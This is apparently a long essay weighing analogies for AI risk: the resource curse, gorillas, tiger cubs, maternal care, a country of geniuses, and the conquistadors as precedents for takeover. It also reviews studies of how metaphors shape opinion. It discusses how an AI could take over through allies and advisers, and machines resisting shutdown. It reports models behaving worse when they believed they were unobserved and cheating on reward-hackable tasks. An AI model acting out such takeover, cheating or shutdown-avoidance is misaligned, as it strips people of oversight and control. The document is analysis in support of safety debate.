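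Oil is also one industry among many. A government that fears running out of oil or buyers has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI could spread through every industry, and it doesn't run out, although the chips and electricity it uses are scarce.

Most oil states sell their oil to foreigners, who can pay for it because their own economies still depend on human work. People in oil states can also emigrate to those economies. More than 36% of people born in Guyana were living abroad in 2020, and many of them had left when its economy collapsed. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no country would need emigrants' labor.

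AI differs from oil in one way that favours ordinary people. A citizen can do very little with a barrel of crude oil, but can use AI to read a ministry's accounts or prepare a lawsuit. This helps only while courts and voters can still act on what the citizen finds, and while the government doesn't have much better AI of its own.

Finally, unlike AI, oil doesn't make decisions. Drago and Laine expect people to control AI for at least a while. Their comparison, like the one with horses, therefore explains how most people could lose influence to a few, but not how those few might lose it too. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains this by describing politicians who formally stay in charge but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

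### Could democracies hold out?

Norway is the best counterexample to both works. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, which let its voters make sure the money served them. Scott Alexander makes a similar case about AI in Astral Codex Ten, calling it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene. He thinks voters who reject wealth taxes today might support them when faced with immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and that governments could remain too powerful for any one AI company to overthrow.

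Drago and Laine agree that good government can break the resource curse, and cite Norway as proof. They doubt that many countries can copy it, since few are as democratic and free of corruption. A stronger reply is that the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens. If oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, about 70% comes from elsewhere, much of it from taxes on what people earn and spend. Norwegians also staff the police, the army and the tax office. Norway's democracy has survived a great deal of oil money, but it hasn't yet been tested under a state that can do without its citizens' taxes and work.

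Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution can weaken people. A government has a reason to keep taxpayers productive, but it can cut off people who live on its payments if they cause trouble. Redistribution is probably still better than leaving people with no income, which would make them even easier to ignore. But it is safest if voters first secure their control over the government, while their work is still valuable.

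### Comfortable without influence

The comparisons with fortunes and galaxies are mostly about how much people would own. Oil states show why even people with a generous income may have little control. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while their influence over the economy and the government shrinks. They contrast it with "absolute disempowerment", in which people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

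The static society that worried Laine would at best be a "much richer Norway", a phrase Alexander quotes. But most people would have so little say that it would be closer to Oman. Norway pays for good public services from its fund, but Norwegians can also vote out the government that manages the fund.

Qatar shows that people can lose political influence with little disruption to a comfortable life. Its citizens are among the richest people in the world and pay no tax on their salaries. In 2021 they elected 30 of the 45 members of the national advisory council, in the country's first such election. Three years later the emir proposed to appoint all 45 himself, and about 90% of voters approved this in a referendum, according to official results.

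## Gorillas, tiger cubs and babies

People rule over gorillas largely because people are more capable, whereas the emir of Qatar rules because of his family and his country's laws, and presumably not because he is far more intelligent than other Qataris. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the gorilla comparison to warn about AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have only as much future as people allow them. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Russell's "gorilla problem" as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. The more capable party in this comparison has aims of its own, unlike an oilfield or a tractor.

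### The second species argument

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called the same idea the "second species" argument. In this argument, people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. AI will eventually outdo people at the tasks on which that control depends. If it doesn't want to obey them, people may become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Ngo thought this version relied on vague concepts, so he split it into four premises. The gorillas' history matches them fairly well.

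| Ngo's premise about AI | The counterpart for gorillas |
|---|---|
| People will build AI much more intelligent than they are | Humans became far more capable than gorillas |
| The AI will pursue large-scale goals on its own | Humans farm, log and mine across whole continents |
| Those goals will conflict with what people want | Humans want the land that gorillas live on |
| The AI will gain control of humanity's future | Humans decide which forests remain |

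The match doesn't show that any of the premises is true of AI. Ngo was most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, third and second, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If someone gave the four premises probabilities of 90%, 60%, 70% and 80% on that basis, the chance that all of them hold would be about 30%.

The second premise is the weakest because evolution gave humans a drive to survive and spread, and AI has a different origin. Ngo thinks this drive mattered to human success as much as intelligence did. He concedes that his arguments about AI's goals may rely too much on treating it like a person. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that even without a survival instinct, a machine will try to avoid being switched off because it can't complete its task once it is off. This is a good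 reason to expect some resistance, but a machine with a small task and a deadline would have much less use for power than one with an open-ended aim. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it easier to believe that AI will act on its own, but it is weak evidence of long-term aims.

On the fourth premise, AI Impacts quotes a 2015 talk in which Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees hadn't flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

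The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a more powerful second species, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. That seems the right use for it. The gorillas' situation shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one, but a forecast about AI needs separate evidence for each of Ngo's premises.

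### Elephants, beetles and calculators

One objection that the research group AI Impacts lists in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which sometimes kill them. Humans may therefore be the only species that came to dominate through intelligence.

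Some readers replied that intelligence may matter little until it passes a threshold, such as the ability to make good weapons or store food. The post had already allowed for a threshold between humans and other animals, but its author saw no strong reason to expect another between humans and AI. Ngo's version doesn't need a second threshold because he assumes that AI will surpass people at the particular tasks that keep them in control. An elephant's intelligence, by contrast, doesn't help it do anything that would threaten beetles.

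AI Impacts makes a related point with calculators, which are better than anyone at arithmetic but don't dominate people. Russell counts this among the arguments that hardly deserve a reply, but it does show that "more intelligent" is too vague and that anyone making the comparison has to specify which abilities matter. Russell is more patient with the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this has done nothing to protect them.

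A cleverer opponent doesn't always win, either. Another reader of the LessWrong post gave the example of two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Even a dim driver beats a rational opponent if he visibly throws away his steering wheel. Similarly, people might threaten to shut down every data centre if AI systems stopped obeying them. The threat would have to be believable, though, and it becomes less so as hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on those data centres.

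### Power from culture

A more serious objection is that people owe their power over animals more to culture, meaning knowledge that they store and pass on, than to individual intelligence. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a reader of the LessWrong post, points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, also credits collective intelligence, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating a fern called nardoo without knowing how the local Yandruwandha people prepared it safely.

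If this is right, a single brilliant machine might achieve as little as a single brilliant explorer. But AI systems start with human culture, because developers train them on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A company can also copy a trained model in minutes, while a human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train. If people's power comes from culture, AI may be able to use culture better than they can.

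The objection still has some force. One reader argued that some of a language model's ability comes from people, since it probably wouldn't have been much use in 1950, when there was no internet for it to learn from. Another argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, which would leave speed as the only real difference between people and AI. But a difference in speed could be enough for people to lose control. Someone who woke for one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual would soon be unable to follow events, let alone direct them. The objection therefore changes the form of the danger more than it removes it. People would be competing with a very large number of fast systems that share what they learn.

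### Stronger and weaker states

AI Impacts also observes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a fair reply to the claim that a gap in power must end in extinction. It is a weaker reply to concerns about control, since Britain governed much of India for almost two centuries before independence in 1947. Counting countries also leaves out peoples such as Aboriginal Australians, who became a minority in Australia and did not gain their own independence when the country did.

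Colonised peoples had the same abilities as their rulers, so they could learn to use the same weapons, courts and newspapers. The rulers also needed their work and taxes. Gorillas have never been able to close the gap with humans in that way, and humans need little from them. Humanity's position would depend on how large its disadvantage was and whether AI systems still needed people. The size of that disadvantage might put humanity closer to the gorillas, since it can't count on catching up.

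### Why gorillas die and where they survive

Hardly anybody wants gorillas to die out. Even so, the number of wild eastern gorillas fell from close to 17,000 in 1995 to fewer than 5,000, as Sullivan (2016) reports in *Lost in the Mist*. The behavioural ecologist Annette Lanjouw says in MAHB's interview *Non-Human Primates on the Brink* that every country with wild apes protects them by law. But companies and governments build roads into the forests, and hunters follow the roads.

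Some people enter the forests of eastern Congo to mine coltan, an ore used in electronics, and some of these miners eat gorilla meat. Someone who buys a phone containing Congolese coltan has nothing against gorillas and has probably never thought about the connection. Hunters kill gorillas on purpose, so "indifference" doesn't quite describe them, but they want meat or money and have no quarrel with the species. The gorillas' decline shows that a more capable species can do enormous harm without hatred, just by wanting the same land for something else. This is a reply to a common objection to warnings about AI, that it would have no reason to hate people.

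Mountain gorillas have done better. Surveys in the Virunga mountains counted 254 of them in 1981 and 604 in 2015 and 2016. Rangers guard them, vets treat the injured, and foreign tourists pay Rwanda $1,500 each for an hour with a gorilla family. *Half of Western Lowland Gorillas May Vanish by 2040*, an op-ed in Live Science, argues that great apes can survive near logging if companies obey the law and follow good environmental practice. In both cases, the apes' survival depends on what people decide. A mountain gorilla is safer than its grandparents were, but it has no more influence over where the park ends or what happens if tourists lose interest.

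The goodwill of some people may also not be enough. Conservationists spent more than $1 billion on orangutans between 2000 and 2019, but orangutan numbers kept falling. *Are We Their Chimps?*, another LessWrong post, suggests that advanced AI will identify with humans as its precursors, much as humans identify to some extent with chimpanzees. Perhaps it will, but wild chimpanzees are also in decline, so the comparison is less reassuring than the post makes it seem.

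### What the gorillas never had

AI developers design and train their models and decide when to release them, whereas gorillas had no such control over people. For now, developers can also withdraw a model that behaves badly. In Hesse's terms, this difference in control is the most important part of the negative analogy, because it bears on what the more capable party wants, which the conclusion depends on. The essay Keep the Future Human also describes AGI as a new species but adds that the outcome depends partly on its developers' choices.

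Russell proposes one such choice in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where he argues for machines that are uncertain about their true objective and therefore defer to people. Suppose a machine's plan has an 80% chance of benefiting people by 10 points and a 20% chance of harming them by 20. The average gain is 4 points if the machine goes ahead regardless, but 8 if it lets people stop it and they do so only when the plan would be harmful. A machine whose objective is to do what people want therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

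But if people chose no better than a coin toss, deferring would gain only 2 points on average, and the machine would do better to ignore them. This safeguard is weakest when the machine understands people's interests better than they do. It also works only if developers succeed in giving the machine the goal of getting people what they want.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to align humans with themselves, and explores how they could have done it well through a series of invented memoirs. In the first, an ant-aligned human building a bridge for his colony runs off to spear an anteater, and cares far more about killing it than about his own safety. Conitzer finds no version that would completely satisfy the ants. Being the designer is an advantage that gorillas lacked, but a designer who understands much less than its creation may not know what to ask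 for.

### The tiger cub

In April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton made a comparison in which people do have a choice at the start. "We are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub," he said in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, adding that the owner should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he put the chance of AI taking control at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess".

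The tiger cub analogy conveys timing better than the gorilla analogy does. A cub's owner can easily give it to a zoo at eight weeks but may have no safe way to move it at two years. Its behaviour as a cub also reveals little about how it will behave as an adult. In 2003, a seven-year-old white tiger that had performed with the entertainer Roy Horn for years mauled him on stage in Las Vegas.

People control adult tigers without much trouble because tigers, though stronger than their keepers, are much less intelligent. A tiger can't work out how its cage is locked or persuade a visitor to open it. It is also born with its nature, so even the kindest upbringing won't make it behave like a dog, whereas an AI system's aims come largely from training. Comparing AI to a predator makes a bad outcome seem likely before the speaker has offered any evidence. An escaped tiger also threatens only its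 owner and perhaps a few neighbours, and everyone else can still make decisions as before.

### Care instead of command

Four months later, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton described how the less capable party might do well. He expects any intelligent agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doubts that people can stay dominant over something smarter than themselves. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton concluded developers should give AI "maternal instincts". The only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby.

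Under command, people set rules and control the off switch, so a system that has other aims has a reason to look for a way around them. A system that cares about people has no such reason, because protecting them is one of its own aims. Hinton thinks most caring AI mothers would choose to keep the instinct, because without it people might die. A human mother would refuse a pill that let her sleep through her baby's crying by making her stop loving it, because she can foresee what would happen to the baby. A superintelligence able to rewrite itself might keep its concern for people for the same reason. But Hinton claimed this only for most of them, and one powerful system without the instinct could be enough to cause a disaster if the others didn't restrain it.

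The obvious criticism is that nobody knows how to give an AI maternal instincts. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton himself said he didn't know how to do it technically. Evolution produced maternal care over many millions of years, through hormones and an attachment to the mother's own offspring, and some mothers still neglect their children. Developers would also have trouble telling saints from schemers, as Cotra's eight-year-old does.

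Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, which is to build both submission to humans and empathy into AI. According to illuminem, Hinton had told CNN that trying to make AI submit was misguided. If an AI's instinct to care for people turned out slightly wrong, an obedient system would let them correct it, but a system that only cared about them might refuse because it sincerely believed it knew best. If Hinton is right that AI won't stay obedient once it is much more intelligent than people, LeCun's extra safeguard would fail when they needed it.

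The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who also spoke at the conference, told CNN that Hinton had framed the issue wrongly. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if Hinton's plan works.

### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby has a great deal of influence over its mother. She may give up sleep, money and a career for it, and she will probably find its crying hard to ignore even when she knows that nothing is wrong. If control just meant being able to change what somebody else does, Hinton would be right that babies control their mothers.

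When the baby's wishes conflict with its mother's view of what is good for it, however, she usually decides. She holds it still for a vaccination while it screams. She also chooses where it lives, what language it learns first and who looks after it, and the baby can't reverse those choices or even know that she has made them. The baby doesn't choose her instincts either. It benefits from its mother, much as Clara benefits from her trustees, but it doesn't control its mother.

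Hinton more or less concedes this in his later wording. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him. He had also warned that a superintelligence could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering sweets. The adult is in charge in both comparisons, which differ only in whether the adult cares about the child's interests.

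People would still make one very large decision in Hinton's future, which is what kind of mother to build. Humanity would first be in the position of Clara's grandmother when she wrote the trust deed, and then in Clara's. If the designers misjudged what people need, later generations would have to persuade the AI to change, and they would disagree among themselves about what to ask for. If the AI acted like a mother whose two children want the same toy, it would settle the disagreement itself.

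The best case for Hinton's comparison is that good mothers don't want their children to stay babies. They let their children make choices, including some bad ones, and eventually stop deciding for them. An AI that cared about people in this way might put important questions to a vote and respect the result even when it disagreed. Unlike children with their parents, people might never become the AI's equals, so they would depend on it to keep its word. As long as it did, they would have a real say in their future. Developers would have to decide before building such an AI whether to aim for that or only for people's comfort.

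## A country of geniuses, visiting aliens and the conquistadors

The mother in Hinton's analogy is a single AI, but a company that has trained one model can run millions of copies of it. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei called these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The comparison presents AI as a whole population that appears within a few years. Other writers have compared AI to visiting aliens and to the Spanish conquistadors for much the same reason.

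### The hopeful country

Each genius would surpass a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, from biology to writing. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and could work on its own for weeks. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or as a team. One million of them at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 10 million people, which is slightly more than the number of full-time researchers in the world in 2018 (about 9 million).

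Even with these numbers, Amodei doesn't expect the country to solve every scientific problem within days, because intelligence isn't always the limiting factor. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a genius still has to wait for cells to grow. Missing data, chaotic systems, the laws of physics, and human rules and habits would also slow the country down.

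His estimate for biology is based on major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that scientists make about one of these a year and that they account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, and the discoveries often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. He infers that more and better minds could make such discoveries ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That might be enough to defeat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer by 95% and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make this list.

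The geniuses in this essay also obey the law and avoid harming people, since an aligned AI wouldn't want to do otherwise. If the AI is unaligned, he writes, "we're back to talking about risks". The essay therefore assumes the AI's good behaviour, which the country's size and skill don't guarantee. One reader showed this in *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans* by swapping the roles. In that version, people live inside the data centre while less intelligent beings run it from outside, and the people might well plan to take over the outer world.

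### What a security adviser would fear

Fifteen months later, Amodei used the same country as a warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines 50 million people, roughly the population of Spain, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, all of them far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. They could also think ten times as fast as anyone else, so they would do the thinking of 500 million people. He then lists five things that should worry a national security adviser. He doesn't say who would end up in control in each case, but his descriptions suggest some answers.

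| Worry | What the country is like | Who would gain control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It has aims of its own | The AI systems |
| Misuse for destruction | Its people work as mercenaries, even for terrorists | Possibly nobody, though millions could die |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or a company owns it | The owner |
| Economic disruption | It trades peacefully | Probably whoever collects its earnings |
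| Indirect effects | Its inventions change the world very quickly | Unclear |

The hopeful essay and the alarming one describe the same abilities but differ in whom the geniuses serve. The comparison helps explain control because a listener naturally wants to know who governs a country. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the organisations that might misuse a country of geniuses, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies like his own. He also thinks the AI itself could take over "either militarily or in terms of influence and control", so a takeover need not involve killing everyone.

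The obstacles that slow down biology would offer less protection here. Cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is, but a genius can break into a computer or flatter a minister without that delay. The geniuses would have no bodies, but Amodei points out that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

Press coverage made the warning sound more certain. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that the country may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, but the essay presents those words as what an official would probably write if such a country had already appeared. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) credited him with a "strong belief" that it would arrive within a year or two, but he had claimed only "a decent chance" of that. The coverage exaggerated the likelihood of such a country, which the comparison can't establish, but not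 the number of geniuses or their abilities.

### Visitors from elsewhere

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which also contains the gorilla problem, has a joke in which a superior alien civilisation emails humanity. In Time's retelling, the email says, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. The joke works because no government that had been warned would wait for the spaceships before making plans, even with decades to spare.

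The alien analogy explains less well who decides, because the aliens choose when to come and people can only get ready. A more accurate version would have several companies on Earth building the aliens' spaceship and competing to finish first.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in *Nexus* (2024) that the letters AI should stand for "alien intelligence". He means that it makes decisions and produces ideas in ways unlike ours, not that it comes from space. One of his examples is a move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

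Visiting aliens would resemble advanced AI in other ways. Any civilisation able to reach Earth would probably be far ahead of us, and its visitors might well be machines, which would survive the journey better than living bodies. Such visitors would need power stations and data centres more than farms, and people would struggle to tell whether the visitors were conscious.

But a first meeting with aliens would probably involve a few officials and great caution, whereas many millions of people already talk to AI every day. AI still depends on people for chips and electricity. Developers can also read and change every number in a model, even if they understand few of them, which allows experiments that nobody could run on a visiting alien. Amodei describes one in which Anthropic researchers altered a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. The model then behaved worse, which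 is a discouraging result.

The main objection to the alien analogy is that AI comes from human culture. Developers train it on human writing and sell it to do human jobs. Amodei says that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from this training, and that later training mostly selects among them. One experiment he describes makes Anthropic's model Claude seem more like a character in a novel than an alien. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where it could. By his account, Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person" and began to misbehave in other ways. The problem went away when the researchers instead told it to cheat whenever possible, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks.

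This weakens the comparison with aliens, but it doesn't make AI safe. The same body of writing contains many stories about machines rebelling, and Amodei worries that models might learn from those too. The comparison is therefore useful as a warning against assuming that AI thinks as we do, but it is a poor guide to what AI will want.

### A few hundred Spaniards

Both the country and the aliens start with an enormous advantage. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used three conquerors from the early sixteenth century to argue that a much smaller advantage might be enough for a takeover. He was answering people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

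| Conqueror | His own men | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor at their first meeting, though resistance lasted until 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Richer states around the Indian Ocean | Seized several of the main trading ports |

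Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains this. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before. By analogy, an AI wouldn't need miraculous weapons to take over, and somewhat better software for drones, hacking and propaganda might be enough.

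The cases show that small forces have sometimes conquered large states, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Kokotajlo denies picking only the winners, arguing that the Americas had no other empires of that size to attack. But Pánfilo de Narváez, another conquistador, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida with similar weapons, and only four survived. Even a large technological gap doesn't always lead to conquest. Japan was far behind the United States when American warships arrived in 1853, and it kept its independence by adopting foreign weapons and industry. Kokotajlo also slightly overstates Afonso's success. He says that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

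### Disease and allies

Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, objected in the comments that disease was the main reason the conquistadors succeeded. Citing historians such as Alfred Crosby, he argued that Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which Indigenous Americans had no immunity. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many of the people defending Tenochtitlan. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett added that Europeans took until the late nineteenth century to conquer most of Africa, where people did have immunity.

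Kokotajlo at first accepted the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books. His best argument against it is that no plague helped Afonso. And if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, an invader outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. But an empire that loses most of its commanders may lose much more than 90% of its ability to fight, so it seems safest to keep the caveat. That isn't very reassuring, because advanced AI could itself cause a lot of disruption.

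Allies matter more to the comparison. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and were fighting their own war. Much of the story also comes from the winners. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war. They had an equally good reason to exaggerate their own cunning.

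The conquistadors' allies weaken the claim that 500 men with slightly better equipment could defeat millions, but they make the comparison a better account of how people might lose control. An AI would not have to defeat humanity if some people were willing to use it against others. Kokotajlo writes, "Military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." Each victory brings in more allies for the next. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers.

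Tlaxcala shows how this can look from the allies' side. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses, and his exhausted men took shelter with the Tlaxcalans, who could have killed them all. A young commander named Xicotencatl wanted to join the Aztecs instead, but the city's rulers overruled him, and Cortés had him hanged the next year. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala kept some privileges, but its rulers could no longer back out of the alliance. A government that relies on AI to beat its rivals might likewise find that its best chance to refuse has passed.

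For years, the Spaniards governed through local nobles and collected tribute through systems the Aztecs had built, so many people kept the same lord, who now answered to the Spaniards. This illustrates well how power can change hands without extinction, although disease and forced labour helped to reduce Mexico's native population by roughly 80% to 90% within a century.

### Do the newcomers form a group?

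A country has a government and visiting aliens presumably have a common plan, but AI systems may have neither. Amodei gives one reason to expect them to act alike. Companies train them in similar ways, perhaps from a handful of underlying models, so many could go wrong at once. But systems with the same fault won't necessarily cooperate. If every copy of a model cared only about succeeding at its own task, two copies bidding for the same contract would each want the other to lose.

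The conquistadors are a partial answer to this, because they were divided. Cortés fought Narváez, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves while still subduing Peru. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could take over while competing fiercely with one another. Still, the Spaniards shared a king and a religion, and most stood to profit from conquest whoever led it. An AI working for the American government and one working for the Chinese government might have no such common interest.

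There could also be several countries of geniuses. Patel's interview with Amodei has a chapter on why China and America can't both have one. If they did, each might stop the other from dominating the world. But like the deterrence Hendrycks proposed, that balance wouldn't give their own citizens control.

Barnett expects AI to become part of human society instead of confronting it from outside. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control even then. Anyone watching for an invasion would have no particular moment to raise the alarm.

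## What tests on audiences have found

The conquistador comparison may make people watch for an invasion and overlook a gradual loss of control, but this is a guess. Researchers can test such guesses by giving people different descriptions and asking them all the same questions. Most who have done this with AI compared whole messages, in which an analogy was at most one part, so we can learn more from their results about messages than about analogies.

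### Beasts and viruses

In the best-known experiments on metaphor, published in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but the crime figures were the same in both. Around seven in ten readers of the beast version suggested tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read the virus version. That gap was larger than the one between Republicans and everyone else. When asked what had influenced them, most readers pointed to the statistics and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

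Gerard Steen and two colleagues published four follow-up experiments in 2014 and found no such effect. They added a version without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked participants for their views before the reading. Readers of every version became more supportive of enforcement, so reading about crime seemed to change their views regardless of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study. With updated materials, they found an effect again.

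On average, metaphors probably have a real but small effect on people's attitudes. A 2002 meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Price Dillard pooled experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found a correlation of about 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes. If half of all listeners agreed with the speaker, that correlation would mean roughly 53.5% agreement among those who heard the metaphor and 46.5% among those who didn't. The effect was larger when the metaphor was fresh, came early in the message and described something the audience already knew. Advanced AI is unfamiliar, so analogies may change attitudes about it less than they change attitudes about crime.

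Some AI researchers treat the matter as more settled than this. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) write that decades of research show that metaphors can unconsciously change people's behaviour. They cite the crime experiments as an example but don't mention the failed replications.

### The comparisons people already use

Cheng and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month, between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like…", and sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each, followed by search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). Genies and other magical figures made up 4%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. The study didn't test whether metaphors change people's minds.

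None of the 20 groups is about weapons, fortunes or oil. One reason is that people were asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, while a bomb or a trust fund describes what AI might do to the world. A few answers mentioned danger. One person compared AI to "a tame wolf" that was cool but might be dangerous, much like Hinton's tiger cub.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that described AI in human terms rose by 34%. People compared it more often to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. Someone who thinks of AI as a helpful assistant may find a comparison with Cortés absurd, so a speaker who makes that comparison probably has to explain first why an assistant might stop taking instructions.

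The metaphors also correlated with people's attitudes to AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date accounted for 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI, and adding the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed raised this to 21%. These figures don't show that the metaphor came first, since someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason.

Experts' comparisons are also correlated with their opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and expected to be able to switch off a system that misbehaved. People in the other thought future AI would be more like a species than a tool.

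Field also tested whether reading could shift these views. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that mostly warns about other technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. The experts' views barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. The texts also differed in argument and style, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of an analogy.

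### A few words or a whole video

Writers often describe AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", without meaning to make a comparison. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language affects people's views of AI. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages about it, then answered more questions on the same topics. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

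The human-like wording made no substantial difference to readers' answers. The questions included whether people might lose control of AI and become unable to turn it off, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and who should be blamed when it causes harm. Hou and colleagues suggest that a small effect might still build up if people read such language for years.

Another 97 people read extracts from published articles about severe dangers from AI. One extract suggested that AI's capabilities might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The readers' views shifted substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. A single reading session can therefore change opinions about AI, but the effect of the nuclear comparison is unknown because the articles contained plenty of other material and no group read them without the comparison.

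Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing analogies in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator. Viewers of the companion video were more inclined than the other groups to believe that the models had mental capacities such as forming intentions or remembering things.

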